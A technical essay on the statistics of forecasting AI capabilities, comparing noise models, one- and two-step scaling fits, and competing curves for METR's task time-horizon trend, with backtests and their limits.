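The variance of a benchmark score is p(1 − p)/m, where p is the expected accuracy and m is the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is 1.6 points at a score of 50% and 0.3 points at 1%. Minimizing RMSE gives errors at both scores the same weight. Kadie (1995) argued in *Seer* for maximum likelihood over ordinary regression when fitting classifier accuracy against the number of training examples.

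RMSE and likelihood can favour different curves. Suppose two models differ in compute by a factor of 100, and on 1,000 questions the smaller one scores 1% and the larger one 50%. Curve A predicts 1% and 52%, and curve B predicts 2% and 50%, so B has half the RMSE of A. But a model with a true success rate of 2% would score 1% or less only about once in a hundred tests, whereas a model with a true rate of 52% would often score 50%. The log-likelihood is 0.8 below its maximum for A and 3.1 below for B, so the observed scores are about 10 times more likely under A. If both are plain logistic curves with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%, A predicts 92% and B predicts 88% at ten times the larger model's compute.

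The binomial distribution accounts only for the limited number of questions. Models also differ from the curve for other reasons, such as their data or random seed, and these differences do not shrink when the benchmark gets longer. The beta-binomial distribution adds this variation by drawing each model's true success rate from a beta distribution, whose mean μ is the value on the curve. The variance of the score becomes

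Var(S) = μ(1 − μ)·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much models vary. This is a case of the general rule, which *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies to prompts, that the variance of observed scores equals the variance of the true rates plus the average binomial variance. If true rates near 50% typically vary by 3 points between models, ρ is 0.0036. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, the binomial variance is then only one thirty-seventh of the total, and a plain binomial likelihood treats each score as 37 times as informative as it is.

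Binomial intervals can be far too narrow, as in the related problem of estimating the error rates of language models that judge answers repeatedly. On one benchmark in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the binomial intervals for the false acceptance rate were about twelve times narrower than the beta-binomial ones. The true rate fell within the binomial intervals in none of 21 settings and within the beta-binomial intervals in 19.

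Even with the right noise model, a small error in the formula at low scores can distort the whole curve when the floor is zero, because the likelihood gives a great deal of weight to the lowest scores, where the noise is small. Such an error can arise, for instance, when small models fail to follow the answer format. The danger is smaller on a four-option benchmark, because the noise at the 25% floor is about 1.4 points with 1,000 questions, nearly as large as in the middle of the range.

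### One step or two

A one-step forecast fits the score directly as a function of compute. A two-step forecast first predicts an intermediate quantity from compute, usually the loss on the correct answers, and then converts it into a score with a second fitted curve. The two-step method is attractive because loss can be measured in small models whose scores have not yet begun to rise. Meta used it for Llama 3.

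The second step can magnify an error in the first. If g is the curve from loss to score, an error ΔL in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by about

ΔS ≈ g′(L)·ΔL + (error in g)

Suppose the score follows a logistic curve and rises from 10% to 90% as the loss falls by 0.5 nats. An error of 0.02 nats, or 1% of a loss of 2, changes the predicted score by 4.4 points in the middle of the curve, but by only 0.8 points where the score is 5%. The error in g also matters more for a large run, because its loss lies below every loss in the fit and the second curve has to be extrapolated too.

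Another error can arise when converting a predicted average success rate into pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) points out that applying 1 − (1 − p)^k to the average success rate p overestimates pass@k, because questions differ in difficulty. If a model always fails half the questions and succeeds half the time on the others, p is 25% and the formula gives a pass@10 of 94%, but the true value is about 50%. The paper proposes letting the success rate vary between questions according to a beta distribution. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a likelihood for a more flexible version, so it can be fitted directly to the counts of successful attempts.

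Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared one-step and two-step forecasts on the same models. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. After rescaling multiple-choice scores so that chance is zero, they fitted accuracy Q with a power law in its logarithm:

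−ln Q = A/C^α

This curve has two parameters and tends to 100% as compute grows. The alternative, a broken law with one bend, has six parameters. Krajewski and colleagues fitted both to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, leaving out scores less than 5 points above chance because they were noisy. They then predicted accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The table gives errors in percentage points, averaged over benchmarks.

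| Method | In-sample RMSE | Mean absolute error on larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| One step, power law | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| One step, broken law | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Two steps, linear second curve | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Two steps, logistic second curve | 1.7 | 4.7 |

The two-step methods fitted and forecast worse, which Krajewski and colleagues attribute to errors that compound from one step to the next. Of the one-step curves, the broken law fitted better but forecast worse. Information criteria would probably not have prevented that choice, because if each benchmark had these average RMSEs and at least 20 runs in the fit, both AICc and BIC would favour the broken law despite its four extra parameters.

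The power law's advantage is slight, however. Each curve gave the better forecast on six of the twelve benchmarks, and the power law had the lower average error because the broken law lost by wider margins. About 60% of the gap comes from ARC-Easy, where the power law was off by 1.9 points and the broken law by 5.6. Neither curve did well on GSM8K, which they missed by 5.6 and 8.1 points.

Two-step forecasts sometimes succeed. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a 7.4-billion-parameter model trained with eight times the largest compute in the fit matched the predicted curves for both the loss on the answers and the benchmark score. This was a single run, and there was no one-step forecast for comparison.

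For longer extrapolations, the best evidence comes from tasks in which the model writes out a solution. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used checkpoints of the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They sampled solutions to 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems, and fitted

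−ln(pass@k) = E + G/C^α

with separate constants for each k. They then predicted the most expensive checkpoint, at 2.16 × 10^22 FLOP, from cheaper and cheaper ones. On GSM8K, for k of 1 or 100, the forecasts held as long as the largest checkpoint in the fit was within about two orders of magnitude of the target. For k of 10,000 the limit was about one and a half. Marin's extrapolation of the Delphi loss, at two and a half orders of magnitude, would have been outside this range.

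Within the limit, the error for k of 1 or 100 levelled off at about 10% of −ln(pass@k). When the pass rate is low, this means a larger percentage error in the pass rate itself. At a true rate of 5%, for example, forecasts could range from 3.7% to 6.7%.

A formula with separate terms for model size and training tokens fitted the same pass rates more closely, but its forecasts for the checkpoint with the most training compute were not significantly better. The team also tried to predict pass rates from the probability that a model gives to reference solutions. On GSM8K, the constants of this second formula barely changed even when the fit used only models trained with about five orders of magnitude less compute than the target, but its forecasts were no more accurate overall. It also needs the target model's probability, so a forecast from compute alone would first have to predict that probability.

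### Models from many developers

The tests described so far keep the recipe nearly constant, but forecasting the next system from any developer requires fitting models with different recipes. Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) was an early backtest of this kind, covering 36 models with 11 architectures. It used a loss formula to put models with different sizes and amounts of data on one scale of compute, then fitted a sigmoid to their scores. The average error one order of magnitude of compute beyond the data was 6 points for overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Individual tasks were much less predictable. More than half had errors below 10%, but some, particularly multiple-choice tasks, had far larger ones.

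Models with the same pretraining compute can have very different scores, largely because of post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore fitted the upper edge of the scores instead of their average. At each level of compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models do not exceed, by minimising a smoothed version of the pinball loss:

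ℓ(r) = 0.98·r if r ≥ 0, and 0.02·|r| if r < 0

where r is the observed score minus the curve. A model above the curve costs 49 times as much as one equally far below it. Minimising the unsmoothed loss is the same as maximising a likelihood with lopsided Laplace noise.

Zhang and colleagues divided the models on a public leaderboard into four consecutive periods, fitted curves to one period and tested them on the next. The I-spline in the table is a flexible rising curve that includes the sigmoid as a special case. Pinball losses are in thousandths. The coverage error is the average gap between 98% and the actual share of models below the curve.

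| Curve | Pinball loss, fitted period | Pinball loss, next period | Coverage error, next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, ignoring compute | 5.35 | 6.23 | 3.6 points |
| Separate constant for each compute range | 4.01 | 5.00 | 2.8 points |
| I-spline | 4.00 | 4.92 | 2.4 points |
| Sigmoid | 4.08 | 4.93 | 2.2 points |

Including compute improved the fit by about a quarter, and most of that improvement carried over to later models. The I-spline's 2% advantage over the sigmoid disappeared in the next period, when the sigmoid had better coverage. A coverage error of 2.2 points is still considerable for a curve that only 2% of models should exceed. The test also includes only later models within the fitted range of compute, so it measures how well the curve holds over time but not how well it extrapolates to larger training runs.

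Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared models of a different kind, on 4,395 language models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor model explains the scores by five hidden capabilities plus noise specific to each task. In Kearns's structured capabilities model, each capability also depends on the logarithm of the number of parameters, which stands in for scale in place of compute. Kearns first transformed each score B with chance level c into

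B′ = ln[(B − c)/(1 − B)]

so that a straight line in B′ corresponds to an S-shaped curve in B. One cannot directly compare the likelihood of a fit to B′ with that of a fit to B, because stretching the scale changes the probability densities. The comparison requires adding ln[(1 − c)/((B − c)(1 − B))] for every score to the log-likelihood of the transformed fit. The same kind of correction applies when comparing a fit to the loss with a fit to its logarithm.

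On the transformed scores, adding model size lowered AIC by about 3,300 points and BIC by nearly as much, so size clearly carries information about scores. But adding size slightly worsened all the measures that psychologists use to check how closely a factor model reproduces the correlations between tasks.

Kearns then tested predictions against observational scaling laws, which summarise a model's scores on other tasks by principal components, the combinations of scores that vary most between models. For each task, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, related them to the lowest 80% of scores on that task, and predicted the top 20%. The mean squared error on the transformed scale was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. The difference between the first two is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of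 it comes from a single task. On 14 of the 19 tasks, though, whichever of these two methods fitted the lower scores better also predicted the top scores better. The test required extrapolating to higher scores, but not to model sizes outside the fitted range.

### What compute leaves out

When a curve is fitted to models from many developers, much of the discrepancy comes from differences between the models, such as their training data, rather than from the shape of the curve. Krajewski and colleagues trained another set of models on C4, a collection of web text, instead of their original mixture, which included code and mathematics. The new models followed similar curves on general questions but stayed at chance level on tasks that involve code or mathematics.

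Post-training and how people use a model have effects at least as large. Zhang and colleagues found that models without post-training score close to the upper edge on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools and measured about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The best public system using the same model reached 62.2%.

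These methods also improve over time. Using a statistical model that includes release date, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model on hard MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. Later models exceeded the estimated upper limit mainly on mathematics.

A discrepancy that depends only on compute, like the one in the worked example for loss, cannot represent such differences, because they occur between models with the same compute. The differences are also not independent noise, because many models on a leaderboard are derived from the same base model and share its strengths.

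Progress over time also distorts the slope of the curve. Suppose that the log-odds of the best score rise by b for each tenfold increase in compute and by d per year through better methods, while the compute of the leading models grows tenfold every T years. In data on leading models, the two causes move together, and a regression on log compute gives a slope of

b + dT

With b = 1, d = 0.5 and T = 2, the fitted slope is 2, twice the true effect of compute. As with the simple machine, a wrong slope can still forecast well while the pattern that produced it continues, but it will overestimate the accuracy of a model that a developer scales up with an old training recipe. A curve fitted within one family of models can recover b, but Pimpale and colleagues note that it underestimates later models because it leaves out the advances between families.

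Pimpale and colleagues measured how much this matters by backtesting six forecasts on 38 models and six benchmarks. Their intermediate steps were Elo ratings, which come from users' choices between two models' answers, and the first principal component of benchmark scores. The table gives the RMSE for later leading models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Input | One step | Through Elo | Through principal component |
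|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |

Here two steps beat one in three of the four comparisons, the reverse of Krajewski's result. There are two likely reasons: the second curve could use all 38 models, while the first used only the leading ones, and a principal component averages out some of the noise in single benchmarks. The ranking is uncertain because each test had so few leading models.

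Release date also predicted better than compute in both two-step forecasts, although it was the worst of the four predictors when the test included all models rather than only the leading ones. An ordinary model released today may be small or poorly trained, so we can infer little about it from its date. For leading models, the date reflects both growth in compute and better methods.

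## Time-horizon trends fitted equally well by different curves

The best-known forecast based on release date rather than compute comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR plots the length of tasks that leading models can complete against the models' release dates, which stand in for compute and everything else that changed between models. There is no theory of how ability should depend on release date, so forecasters choose a curve based on the data and their own expectations.

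### From task attempts to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% probability. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI spends on it. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

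METR calculates the trend in two stages. It first fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p is the probability of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how fast success declines as tasks get longer. The second stage is an ordinary regression of log h on release date, where a straight line means exponential growth. In the 2025 study, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

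Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted the time-horizon data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. METR's web page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also rejects a logistic trend, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. Until it slows, small changes in the data can greatly change the ceiling of a fitted logistic curve.

### Four trajectories with the same fit

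In February 2026, Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, replaced METR's two stages with a single Bayesian model. It comes from item-response theory, which test designers use to score exams. Each AI model has an ability θ, and each task has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones:

P(success) = 1/[1 + e^(−a(θ − b))]

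In the statistical model Moss used, a task's difficulty is linear in the logarithm of the time it takes humans, plus a random deviation. These deviations are large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than expected is as hard as a typical task that takes humans 4.7 times as long. An AI model's ability follows a trend in release date, plus its own deviation. Moss tried four shapes for this trend and kept the rest of the statistical model fixed. A linear trend in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The table gives the mean date at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets. The 125-year threshold comes from forecasts of when AI could fully automate coding.

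| Trend in ability | Parameters | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss compared the four trends by their leave-one-out scores. Each score is the sum of the log-probabilities that a model assigns to each observation when fitted to all the others. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, and the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.067 for every trend.

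The forecasts are much further apart. The mean dates for reaching a time horizon of 125 years differ by 31 months between the linear and quadratic trends, which is longer than the linear trend's whole 95% interval. Going from one month to 125 years requires about 10.6 doublings. This takes nearly four years at the linear trend's doubling time of 4.3 months, but only about two years under the quadratic trend.

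The trends nearly tie partly because of how the score works. When one task result is left out, the model's results on the other tasks still determine its ability quite precisely, so the trend in release date adds very little to the prediction. Two trends can therefore score almost the same even if one would predict the next model much better. A direct test would leave out whole models, starting with the latest.

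Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior for that date barely differed from the prior, so the data provided almost no information about it.

A METR researcher replied that the measurements go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that only the linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. When Moss added the older data, the scores came even closer together, within about 3 points. This doesn't refute the researcher's guess, because the score changes so little with the choice of trend. With the older data included, there was also a bend in mid-2024, around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that no single smooth trend fitted well.

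The early measurements are also harder to compare with the recent ones. When METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have needed substantial changes to the tools around them. Deciding whether a model from 2019 should influence a forecast for 2030 also requires a judgement about how AI progress works, because the older data help to choose between curves only if one process has driven progress throughout.

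### A sigmoid and its later test

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a plateau equally well. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025:

h(d) = γ/[1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂))]

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The fitted curve had its inflection point, after which growth slows, on 6 June 2025. Its in-sample mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. In RMSE, that is about 5 minutes against 18.

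The comparison measured errors in minutes, but METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon. As Ge and colleagues acknowledge, this put the exponential at a disadvantage. If the errors in minutes were independent and Gaussian, the result would be overwhelming evidence for the sigmoid, whose AICc would be about 34 points lower even after the penalty for its extra parameter.

Fitting by squared error in minutes also rests on a poor assumption, that errors are about the same number of minutes for every model. It treats a 10% miss on GPT-5, whose horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes, as equal to predicting almost 18 minutes for GPT-4, whose horizon is about 4 minutes. As a result, the last few models almost entirely determine the curve. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so it is more plausible that errors are about the same percentage for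 every model.

Later models provide a better test. A sigmoid levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, which here is 6 June 2025. The leading models released just before and after that date were OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. A forum post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's horizons for them as 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly 3 to 3.7 hours.

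METR published a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, so a model had already passed that ceiling when the preprint appeared on 9 February 2026. Eleven days after the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and even the lower end is above the sigmoid's ceiling.

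In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It added much longer tasks in its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is more than ten times the sigmoid's ceiling. The change of tasks makes the exact ratio uncertain, but it could hardly explain a tenfold difference.

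Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts, in which the base model's ability B multiplies the contribution of reasoning R:

h = γ₁B(1 + γ₂R)

Each part follows its own sigmoid, with an inflection point on 21 November 2024 for the base model and one projected for 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined projection stayed close to METR's until early July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's seven-month doubling trend reaches about 7 hours in July 2026 if it runs through GPT-5's horizon in August 2025. The two-part model could not rise much above about 14 hours, so a horizon of a work week contradicts it too, though by a smaller factor.

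Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts were fragile, and did not present either curve as a rigorous forecast. They noted that all their fits were in-sample and called for tests on later data. Those tests rule out their inflection dates but not a later plateau. A sigmoid is only 6% below the matching exponential four doubling times before its inflection point, and 50% below at the inflection point. Because each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two, METR probably could not detect a slowdown until it was well under way.

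The older exponential was also too low. In January 2026, Cotra noted that the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40, which is about a work week and twice what the old trend implied. By March, Cotra considered this forecast much too conservative. A straight line was a much better guide than the sigmoid, but its slope depended on how much past data the fit included.

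### Epoch's backtest of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested trends on AI models left out of the fits. It compared eight curves on four measures of capability: METR's log horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many benchmarks), an index of mathematics scores, and an index from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. The study used BIC only to decide whether one of the eight, a piecewise line, should have a break.

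Epoch ranked the curves by how well they forecast. It fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the later ones, then added one model to the fit and repeated the process. The main score was the RMSE over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch tested the ranking's stability by removing individual observations or short stretches of data and counting how often another curve ranked first.

Three of the four measures, including METR's horizon, provided strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a single straight line since 2023. Across these three, a pair of straight lines performed best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line performed best.

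The backtest was therefore more conclusive than Moss's comparison, but it didn't determine the shape of the acceleration, because several accelerating curves did almost as well on each measure. The pair of lines implies a constant doubling time from now on, whereas a quadratic or a hyperbola implies doubling times that keep getting shorter.

Six months is too short to tell these possibilities apart. Suppose two trends have the same horizon and growth rate today, but one keeps growing at that rate while the other's number of doublings per year rises by 0.5 every year. After six months, their horizons differ by about 4%, far less than the uncertainty in a single measurement. After five years, they differ by a factor of 76.

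The success of the pair of lines also depends on treating reasoning models as a separate group, a decision that required information beyond the scores. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have known to do this, so the backtest probably makes the pair look somewhat better than it would have been as a real forecast. Epoch also points out that the boundary between the groups is unclear, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer at around the same time.

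### How the likelihood changes the horizons

All these trends start from estimated horizons, which depend on the likelihood assumed for each task attempt. Barry (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note for METR, examined that stage. For each AI model, METR chooses h and β to maximise

Σ w·[S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

where S is the share of successful attempts at a task and p is the predicted probability. The weight w is one over the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so that large families of similar tasks do not dominate.

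This likelihood heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose the curve gives very short tasks a 99.9% chance of success, but the model succeeds 90% of the time. The average penalty is 0.69, versus 0.33 for a curve that predicts 90%. The squared difference between the two rates is only 0.01, so it would have little effect on a least-squares fit. Maximum likelihood reduces the penalty by flattening the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon of the strongest models and lowers their 80% horizon.

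Barry demonstrated the effect by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve its performance, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. An earlier mistake had a similar cause. Until March 2026, METR's software included a penalty on steep slopes, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The table shows how other choices affect the estimate for Opus 4.6. The correction for noisy task lengths adds more noise to the lengths, measures the effect on the horizon and extrapolates back to zero noise.

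| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard logistic curve | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Standard curve, corrected for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noisy task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

All of these fall within the wide 95% interval, but they affect how fast progress appears. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. An increase from 5 hours to 12 in that time means a doubling every two months, while an increase from 5 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes means a doubling about every four months, which is close to the existing trend. The correction would probably lower the figure for Opus 4.5 too, so the true change may lie between the two. The apparent acceleration between these two models could therefore be an effect of the success curve.

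Held-out data did help to choose between success curves. Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it. The version with one slope for all AI models predicted best by both squared error and log-likelihood, so estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the shared-slope version as their baseline and tried to improve on it, with data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They first addressed the assumption that repeated attempts are independent. If they were, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. METR gives a similar example for GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its horizon (90 minutes to 3 hours) and always failed on another third. Six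 independent attempts with a 50% chance of success each would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time.

Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model therefore uses a beta-binomial distribution, which gives less weight to repeated attempts. Barry tried a similar distribution with a correlation of 0.1 between attempts, which means that eight attempts provide as much information as 4.7 independent ones.

They also let the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI bend. In place of a straight line in log time, they used a smooth rising curve f, the same for all AI models. The fitted curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for AI. In a simplified form, the horizon satisfies

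f(log₂ h) = α/β

where α is the AI model's ability. A small gain in ability raises log₂ h by the gain divided by βf′, where f′ is the slope of f. Where f is nearly flat, the horizon jumps. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their two new models by predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit. Both models had better average scores than the baseline under all 12 combinations of scoring rules and weights. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the curves nearly coincided for the strongest AI models. The new likelihood therefore changes the middle of the historical trend more than its latest points, which can affect the curvature of a quadratic or piecewise line. Nguyen and Fithian did not use release dates in their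 fits and do not dispute the exponential growth.

The 80% horizon is much less certain. METR estimated 42 minutes for what was probably Opus 4.5. Moss's model gives about 110 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but only about 5 minutes when averaging over all tasks of a given length, because the hardest tasks pull the average success rate down. A statistician who works with METR built another Bayesian model that also averages over tasks, and got values about twice METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suspects that Moss's model treats errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

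The doubling time is more robust, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the trend up or down without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the calculation. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At 4.3 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast date by about five months, whereas the choice between a linear and a quadratic trend moved the forecast date for a 125-year horizon by 31 months. The slope could also be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, but this bias remains untested.

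### What the likelihood leaves to judgement

The data cover thousands of task attempts but only a few dozen AI models, and far fewer that were leading when they came out. The many attempts make likelihood and held-out tests quite informative about how success declines with task length. These tests support a common slope and correlated attempts, and the estimated doubling time for recent models barely depends on the remaining details. With so few models, the most informative evidence about the shape of the trend has come from new ones.

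An index of the capabilities of Anthropic's models provides a related case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that data from the public models alone could fit either steady progress with a single jump or a faster rate of progress, but that the company's unreleased models rule out the first. With those models included, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

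Long forecasts also need an assumption about tasks that nobody has timed yet. Nguyen and Fithian point out that f may be flat or steep beyond the roughly 30 hours their data cover. A flat f would make the horizon rise sharply without any acceleration in ability, while a steep f would slow the horizon's growth even if ability kept rising steadily. This is the same problem as model discrepancy outside the range of the data, and it would remain even if a forecaster knew the future path of ability exactly.

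Forecasters then rely mostly on prior judgement to assign each trend a probability. If a forecaster splits the weight for accelerating trends equally between Moss's quadratic and power law, their average date for a 125-year horizon is about March 2030. Each 10 percentage points of weight moved to the linear trend delays the average by almost three months. If the saturating trend gets 20% of the weight, an average date is meaningless because that trend almost never reaches a 125-year horizon. The forecaster can still state the probability of reaching it by a given year, but at least a fifth of the distribution then depends on a belief about plateaus that the fit neither supports nor rules out.
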